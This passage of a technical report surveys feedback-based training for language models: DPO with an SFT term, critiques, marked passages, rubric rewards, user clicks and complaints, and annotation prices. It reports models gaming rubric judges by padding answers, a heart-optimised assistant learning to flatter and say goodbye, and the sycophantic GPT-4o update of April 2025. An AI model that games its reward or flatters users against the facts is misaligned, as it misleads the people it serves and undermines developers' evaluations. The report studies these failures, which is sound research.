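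A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always harmful, because in an open-ended task the probability may move to responses that are just as good. But the fall rarely reverses with further training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data became even less likely in each of the next three.

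A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)$$

The weight α sets the strength of the added term. With α at 0.1, the loss is now 0.5 higher when both responses fall than when the chosen response rises, so training favors the second case. The term also brings back a weakness of imitation, since it rewards copying everything in the chosen response, including its flaws.

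Evidence for adding an SFT term is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the loss of refusals more effectively. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference loss and needs no reference model, beat DPO by 4.1 points in Li's math tests but trailed it by 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in Tang and Feng's. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from the SFT term when they trained on fresh responses to math problems, because the probability of the chosen responses did not fall much without it. The term therefore makes most sense for pairs collected before training, and developers can check whether they need it by tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses during training.

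## Critiques, marked passages and scoring criteria

A preference label gives a model at most one bit of information about two responses, however long they are. It usually gives less, because annotators make mistakes. If an annotator picks the better response 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's agreement rate implies, each label carries about 0.37 bits.

The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. Suppose an annotator compares two 600-word travel plans. One has a sensible route but the wrong museum opening hours, and the other has the right hours but wastes a day on driving. If the annotator picks the first, DPO treats the whole plan as preferred, including the wrong hours. The model would need many more comparisons to learn that the annotator chose it for the route. Annotators can give the reason directly by writing a critique, marking passages in the response, or listing criteria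 that a good response should meet.

### Training on written critiques

To train on a critique, a developer usually has the model revise its own response. A person criticizes the response, and the model writes several revisions with the critique in its prompt. The developer keeps the revision with the highest automatic score. SFT then trains the model to produce that revision from the original prompt alone, since nobody will supply a critique when a user asks a question.

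In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used written critiques to train GPT-3 to summarize Reddit posts. They wrote 100 critiques themselves, sampled 20 revisions for each, and kept the revision closest in meaning to the critique. Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on these revisions to the posters' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. The test covered only 100 posts, and each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

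For a larger experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators for 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator compared two summaries, criticized a third and wrote an ideal one, so the researchers could test three kinds of feedback on the same posts. The data and the human evaluations cost $40,000 in total.

The model trained on revisions had a win rate of 31.3% against human-written summaries, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on annotators' ideal summaries and 27.3% for the one trained on unrevised model summaries. The advantage of critiques over demonstrations is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. These win rates are lower than in 2022 partly because the new human summaries were much better; evaluators preferred them to the posters' own summaries 72% of the time.

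Comparisons helped more than critiques. A reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from a model with no further training, and these summaries beat those from every SFT method. Using the reward model to pick from the revision-trained model's summaries raised the win rate to 50.8%, though this figure comes from a separate evaluation.

The critiques also accounted for only part of the improvement in the revisions. When the model revised its summary without a critique, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. A critique raised this to 63.9%, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. When trained with only 100 of the new critiques, the model did worse than the one that had written the original summaries. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that their 2022 critiques worked better because they often specified what the revision should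 include.

### Critiques for harder requests

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project collected critiques of 2 to 10 sentences on 81,642 responses and used them to train a model that writes critiques. A second model, trained on annotators' edits, then revises the response. Together, the two models raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard from 85.0 to 87.0, without a person critiquing or editing those responses.

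Wang and colleagues tested whether the critiques mattered by training an editor without them. It scored 84.5 on Arena-Hard, while an otherwise identical editor with critiques scored 86.4. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the editor without critiques did better, by 67.4% to 64.4%. Critiques therefore seem most useful for difficult requests, where an editor may not find the fault without help.

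Generating more drafts and critiques for each prompt raised the Arena-Hard score to 92.7. The team then used SFT to train the original model on this larger system's answers, which raised the model's score from 85.0 to 88.4 without any critiques or editing when it answers. People also compared the system's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. They preferred the system's answer on 16, preferred the original model's on 7, and found the two about equal on 21. The other six had invalid responses. These results are encouraging, but there were too few prompts to rule out chance.

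Reinforcement learning can also use critiques. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that rewarding a model for both its first answer and its revision improved the revisions but barely improved the first answers. They instead trained the model to produce the revision from the original prompt, weighting each revision by how far its reward exceeded the first answers' average. If the first answers average 0.4 and every revision scores 0.9, each revision gets a weight of 0.5. Comparing the revisions only with one another would give them all a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

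This method beat GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. A model wrote the critiques, so the result is only indirect evidence for paying people to write them. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained with critiques in its prompt may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

### Marking good and bad passages

A critique may not identify which sentence is at fault. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had annotators highlight the passages they liked and disliked. The annotators read a question, a source document and two long responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ticked reasons for each highlight from a list, such as a factual error or needless repetition, and picked the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages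 and 0.5 liked ones per response.

The same Llama model then revised the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of the response to the end. A response with three disliked passages gives four successive versions and three preference pairs, with the later version in each pair as the chosen response. The two versions in a pair differ mainly in one revised passage, so the label is much more specific than in an ordinary comparison. In total, 277 responses gave 1,303 pairs.

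Marking passages took little extra time, because annotators already have to read both responses closely. The full task took 455 seconds per pair of responses, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone.

CH-Wang and colleagues ranked the trained models by Elo score, which is a Bradley–Terry score in different units. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Preference pairs used in training | Elo from people | Elo from a model judge |
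|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original response and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original response and full revision | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every step of the revision | 1634 | 1629 |

The extra 9% of annotation time is best compared with the rise from 1465, the score for ordinary comparisons, to 1634, which is an expected win rate of about 73%. CH-Wang and colleagues compare it with the rise from 1612 to 1634, but the model that scored 1612 had also learned from marked passages, so those 22 points required no extra annotation. They amount to an expected win rate of 53%, and the difference is not statistically significant.

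The human evaluation was small, with four people making 263 comparisons among seven models on 40 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the lead of marked passages over ordinary comparisons runs from 4 to 247 points, or an expected win rate between 51% and 81%. Across the model judge's 2,898 comparisons, the lead was 253 points. Marking passages therefore probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

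Annotators may not need to mark as many passages. When the researchers cut the step-by-step pairs from 1,303 to 277, the model still scored 1620 with human evaluators. If marking one or two passages works nearly as well, annotators could spend the time saved on more responses.

Pairs of responses that differ in a single passage can be hard to train on. DPO sometimes failed badly on the step-by-step pairs, much as Razin and colleagues found with pairs of similar responses, so the team used a related loss designed for near-identical pairs. The annotators also rarely marked the same passages. This is less of a concern because nobody had told them to mark every flaw, and one annotator might well accept another's marks.

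### How a rubric becomes a reward

Critiques and highlights apply to a response that already exists. A rubric lists what any response to a prompt should do, so a model judge can apply it to thousands of new responses during reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the share of the total weight that a response earns:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

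Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that response *y* to prompt *x* meets the criterion and 0 if not. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a doctor writes three criteria for the answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when the fever needs urgent care | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Lists other warning signs | 3 | Met | Met |
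| Describes how to take a temperature | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

If these were the only two responses, their average reward would be 0.65. GRPO would make response A more probable and response B less probable.

The best-known expert rubrics come from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on medical conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues count 48,000 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower.

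Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medicine and science. It scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's scores from 1 to 10. A language model had written most of these rubrics from reference answers. To compare them with physicians' rubrics, the researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested the models on 1,000 others.

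| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert-approved answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from a good answer. A team with limited expert time could therefore ask for one careful answer per prompt and have a model turn it into criteria. Much of the gain came from showing the judge a reference answer, which added 7.8 points. Replacing that answer with a rubric based on it added another 4.2.

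In these tests, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which generally worked better than adding up the weights. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and graded the final models, using the same kind of criteria for both. The scores may therefore overstate how much the answers improved.

### When a model games the criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. To find the judge's errors, they had three stronger models check the criteria that it had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges often accepted one half of a two-part criterion, credited a claim that the response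 only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A better judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts, but the same models grading without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

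The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% covered errors and unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the judges without rubrics were also models, but the pattern fits a policy that earns points by adding material.

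Adding up the points makes this worse, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). In the fever example, a response with only the urgent-care advice earns 0.5. Response B earns the same without that advice, by meeting the two easier criteria. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria for each prompt, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. Its answers also became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and still failed both of the physicians' criteria.

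The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit only when a response met every criterion in a group. They also added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. If the first two criteria in the fever example form a group, response A keeps its 0.8, while response B falls to 0.2. Grouping can be harsh, since a response with only the urgent-care advice would now earn nothing. In the experiment, grouping raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' consensus criteria to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's consensus score.

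Rubric training helped most with writing. Two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the rubric-trained model's writing to the untrained model's in at least 98% of comparisons. They also preferred it in general dialogue (76% and 55%), but they disagreed about science and preferred the untrained model in medicine. Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 39.2 to 45.6 with ordinary rubric training and to 46.9 with grouped criteria. But SFT on example answers from a public rubric dataset reached 45.0, so that simpler method is worth trying first.

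Even a useful rubric can become harmful if training continues too long. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising.

The researchers reduced the damage by randomly leaving out 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so the model could not rely on a trick that satisfied one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when they left out half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peak changed little (69.8 against 67.5), so checking occasionally with a stronger judge and stopping training when its score peaks would give most of the benefit.

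With the full rubric, the model's responses also became more alike late in training. This loss of variety matters in creative work, and ordinary criteria cannot detect it because a rubric scores one response at a time. Updating the criteria during training can catch some problems, but *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that these updates respond only to behavior the model has already shown.

### Effort, evidence and reuse

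| | Written critique | Marked passages | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's effort | From a sentence or two to a long paragraph per response | 9% more time than a comparison, in one study | About ten criteria per prompt in HealthBench |
| Reuse | Mainly the response it describes | Mainly the response it describes | Every response to the prompt |
| Best evidence | Human evaluation on 698 posts, with older models | One study with 40 prompts and four evaluators | Many experiments, mostly graded by models |

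A short reason for a comparison is probably the cheapest critique to collect. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that an annotator already has to work out why one response is better before choosing it. Rubrics that a model wrote for the same examples were about 7.7 times as long as the annotators' reasons. A rubric takes more thought to write, but its cost per response becomes very small when a judge applies it throughout training.

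Developers have also found ways to reuse written reasons. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on whether AI assistants' messages revealed private information. When a model judge scores a new response during training, it also receives the labels and explanations that people gave for two earlier responses to the same prompt. This can work better than training a separate reward model on the annotations, because the judge can still use people's reasons.

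In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned the HelpSteer3 critiques into general criteria. A language model extracted yes-or-no judgments from each critique, such as whether the code was readable, and had to quote the words that supported them. The team kept a judgment only if all the annotators had made a similar point about the response, which reduced the number of judgments from 1.2 million to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted judgment 88.9% of the time.

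Reward models trained on these judgments outperformed those trained on comparisons of matching data, and users can choose which criterion the model applies. A team that already asks annotators for a reason with each comparison could try this before paying experts to write rubrics from scratch.

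## Feedback from users of deployed systems

Users of a deployed model also judge its responses. They are unpaid, and they know better than any annotator what they wanted. But nobody trains them or checks their judgments, and most never record one.

### From clicks and complaints to labels

Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately judge a response, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. Developers can also infer implicit feedback from what users do next, such as rephrasing the question.

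| Signal | Label it gives | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji reaction | Good or bad, for one response | Most users, who never react |
| Side-by-side choice in a product | A preference pair | Users who skip the choice |
| Public arena vote | A preference pair from two anonymous models | People who came to get something done, not to test models |
| Rephrasing or complaint | Bad, sometimes with a description of the fault | Users who give up without replying |
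| Continuing the chat | Good, if the user replies within a set time | Users who left because they had their answer |

ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena does this for every prompt. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena conversations are shorter than everyday ones and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. That may be one reason arena votes were the worst of the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested with DPO.

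Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. Silence is a poor negative label because most satisfied users are silent too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that some responses attract more feedback than others regardless of quality.

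Suppose 80% of readers are happy with a correct tax calculation and 60% are happy with a warm birthday message. If 1 in 1,000 happy readers reacts to the calculation and 3 in 1,000 react to the message, the calculation gets 0.8 reactions per 1,000 readers and the message gets 1.8. A model trained to predict reactions would score the message higher, although fewer readers were happy with it. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how likely people are to react to each kind of response.

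### Which users choose carefully?

Side-by-side choices avoid the problem of silence, but some users click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find them. The product shows one response from a stronger model, A, and one from a weaker model, B. The probability that a user picks A is then:

$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta \left( \mu - \tfrac{1}{2} \right)$$

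Here μ is the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer A, and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full care). If μ is 0.74, then in 50 comparisons a careful user picks A about 37 times and a random clicker about 25. An algorithm estimates each user's η from how often they pick A, and the developer discards the choices of the least attentive users.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for a careful person. They compared DPO training on all the choices with DPO training on only those of the most attentive 80% of users. Filtering raised the win rate over the original model from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in another. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, because careful and careless users then look alike.

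Real users would be harder to sort, because few will make 50 choices and someone who dislikes the stronger model's style would look careless. The method also requires a company to show customers responses it expects to be worse.

### Learning from what users say next

Users who want a better answer often say so in their next message. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half of the later messages in long conversations contained feedback, almost all of it negative.

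Praise was also less reliable than it seemed, because some users praised a model to encourage it to keep complying with a harmful request. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints.

Finding complaints at scale requires a model, and GPT-4o-mini did this poorly. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Two people labeling the same conversations agreed much more closely (a kappa of 0.70), so most of these errors came from the model.

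The researchers then tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original requests, with or without the complaint in its prompt. The researchers used SFT to train two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these answers at a time. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has long, detailed requests from real users. The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT use.

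| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on short questions but the worst scores of any training data on complex ones. A likely reason is that complaints often add wishes missing from the original request. Training on the revised answers then teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes, which helps with vague questions but makes answers worse when users have already said everything they want.

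Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The correction is useful for this user, but other people asking for pasta may want cheese. They had a model sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

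The researchers kept those complaints and tested whether models could have found the faults without them. They also made four flawed versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, and wrote simulated complaints about the errors. A larger and a smaller model then revised the answers with and without the complaints.

| Faults fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
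|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Model judges often missed the improvement. In real cases where only the revision made with the user's complaint fixed the fault, a strong judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that earlier studies undervalued user feedback because they relied on model judges.

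This could explain part of the earlier result, but probably not all of it, since using complaints led to better results on MT-Bench with the same judge and instructions. The figures for real complaints are also uncertain. A model decided whether each revision had fixed the fault, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The larger model needed help with fewer than one in seven of the planted errors.

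The DRIFT method of Wang and colleagues builds preference pairs from users' complaints. A model labeled 12% of 88,920 WildChat conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. In each pair, the rejected response is the one that drew the complaint. The model being trained writes the chosen response from a prompt that includes the complaint and an instruction to improve, and nobody checks that the new response is better.

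Two rounds of DPO on about 11,000 such preference pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 55.1 to 58.3. In a test with about 4,000 pairs, the smaller model scored 51.1 when the rejected responses came from real complaints and 48.9 when the model wrote them itself, so using real failures seems to have helped.

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are less convincing. The smaller model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, but most of that gain came from a warm-up on 491 pairs in which a revised answer had satisfied the user. The warm-up alone raised the rate to 42.1%.

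### Training for hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train directly on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI assistant can attach to a response. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later, though keen users may just be more likely to do both.

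Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The team collected a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a small model to predict whether a response would get one. The predictor worked well as a test before release. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

The team added a reward based on hearts to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to the resulting models. With the lower weight, hearts rose by 9.7%, but the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With the higher weight, hearts rose by 28%, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

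People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% with the higher weight, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. It repeatedly said goodbye to one user who was typing gibberish. The predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, which few people reward with a heart, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

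### CharacterFlywheel

Meta came to use the same signals more cautiously in its work on social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team ran another round of RLHF, in which paid annotators compared alternative responses to recent conversations. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week.

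The main reward came from the annotators' preferences. The team also trained predictors of five user signals: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. Only the predictors for thumbs up and continuing the chat were reliable enough to keep. In a small study, these two predictors and the annotator-based reward model mostly ranked the same versions as better.

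That agreement did not make them safe to optimize. Nie and colleagues found four biases that a model could exploit in reinforcement learning:

| Bias | What happens in the data | What the predictor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer | To prefer a long answer to a useful question |
| Ending bias | Users click thumbs up as they leave, when flattery and thanks are common | To reward flattery and farewells |
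| Uneven label ratios | Romantic role-play and image requests draw different proportions of positive and negative labels | To recognize the activity instead of judging quality |
| Confounding context | Users who were already pleased tend to stay pleased | To score the earlier conversation instead of the latest response |

A predictor can have all four biases and still forecast clicks accurately, because the biases reflect real patterns in how users click. The biases become harmful when training changes the model's responses to fit them. For instance, asking fewer clarifying questions would raise the predicted score without making users happier.

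The failure of version 12 added to the team's doubts. On user conversations, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. With real users, the share of days on which people chatted barely changed, and the amount of chatting among those who did chat fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. However, the results do not separate the effect of the user-signal predictors from that of the other rewards.

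The team then used the predictors only to help rank samples. A model generates several responses to a prompt, the predictors' scores help rank them, and the best response becomes an SFT example if it scores high enough. The predictors can still favor a flattering response, but only one the model has already generated, whereas reinforcement learning would keep training the model to be more flattering.

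Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use of the product, with the amount people chatted rising by as much as 19.4%. Annotators supplied the main reward, so these gains are weak evidence for the value of the user signals. Chatting more may also not be good for users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users when the facts did not warrant it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

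OpenAI's update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably worsened the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and it cannot show how much the clicks contributed because so many changes were made at once.

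OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of behavior, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the new reward had trained the model to improve.

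By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users opt in to an early trial. Behavior and personality problems can now block a release even when the user numbers look good. This last change matters most because the company overruled its testers' warning in April.

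### Do people prefer agreement to accuracy?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all of the five AI assistants tested. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Agreeing with users is often appropriate, however, because they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. A model labeled the claims in users' messages as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and scored how far each response agreed with them. The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the one that agreed more than the one that agreed less.

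| | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the claim that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter. In the arena votes, however, people favored agreement most when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so they may have a personal stake in being told they are right that paid annotators reading someone else's messages lack. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

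None of the three datasets consists of thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, which may be more or less biased than arena votes. Over-optimization can amplify even a slight preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often each combination of agreement and validity occurs in a dataset, then rebalancing it before training.

### What free labels cost

Each click costs the developer almost nothing, but usable data costs more. At one heart per 1,000 messages, Meta's 100,000 hearts came from about 100 million messages. The CharacterFlywheel team had to remove unsafe material and near-duplicates, limit any one character to 3% of the data, and balance the sample by language, purpose and length of conversation. It still paid annotators to judge the result.

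Loss of privacy is a larger drawback, and much of it falls on users. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the richest data often comes from the most private exchanges. Meta screens CharacterFlywheel conversations for identifying details before they reach annotators or models. But an account of a divorce or an illness can identify someone to people who know them, even without a name.

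Consent is clearest for explicit feedback, such as a thumbs down, because users know that they are judging a response, though they may not realize that the whole conversation may go into training. A user who closes the window has no reason to think that this counts as a rating.

More intrusive signals can be more informative. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used their webcams to track where they looked as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding this data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. A company that wanted the same data from its customers would need to ask them for access to their cameras.

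WildChat offered its users a more explicit trade, free access to GPT models in return for their conversations. This makes consent easier to establish but excludes people who would rather pay than share what they write.

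## Prices, wages and total spending

Published prices for a single human comparison range from 10 cents to about $10, partly because of differences in who does the judging and how much they have to read. The prices also vary because some are wages and others come from a vendor's price list. Most leave out the cost of recruiting annotators, writing guidelines and checking the results.

### What researchers report paying

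Lee and colleagues estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that a human comparison of Reddit summaries costs $0.67. They base this on about 304 words per comparison and Google Cloud's price at the time of roughly $0.11 per 50 words for classification work. Because that is a list price, the estimate includes Google's margin, but it leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge.

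Researchers who hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk paid less per judgment. Bansal and colleagues spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings at $18 an hour, an average of $0.17 per judgment. They had four people judge every item, so each pair cost about $0.67 at the average price. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports $720 for 2,000 comparisons, or $0.36 each. In China, *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a cost of ¥6.3 (about $0.90) per pair for labels from three people.

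Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, estimate that labeling each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If the quickest labels were also the cheapest, the project paid the equivalent of $36 an hour for those and $8.40 an hour for the slowest. Several of the researchers annotated without pay. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace, 100,000 labels would take 33 to 50 weeks.

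Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use $1.30 per example as the price of commissioning human preference data. They divided the $60,000 or more that Ganguli and colleagues paid crowd workers for a 2022 project by the number of examples, which gives $1.30 to $1.55. The workers held conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful responses, so each example took more work than choosing between two finished responses.

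Expert judgments vary even more in price. *RAVEL* (2026) reports that writing experts with at least a bachelor's degree earned $10 for every nine texts they scored, or $1.11 per score. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores of legal documents from practicing lawyers, whose time they valued at about $48,500, or $16 per judgment. This is an estimate of what the time was worth rather than what the researchers spent, since many of the lawyers worked for free. It assumes $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for those who came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

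The lawyers took less than half as long to make a comparison as to score with a rubric. If the same mix of lawyers did both, a comparison cost at most about $10.50 and a rubric score at least $21. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubric scores. The researchers had created the differences in quality by prompting a model, so the advantage could be smaller for ordinary legal drafts.

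Writing a rubric is a separate job from applying one. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, each rubric would cost $29.50. *ProfBench* (2025) describes a much larger task, in which an expert devises a prompt, writes 15 to 60 criteria and then annotates responses. This takes 10 to 20 hours and would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the same rate, excluding the reviewers who approve each stage.

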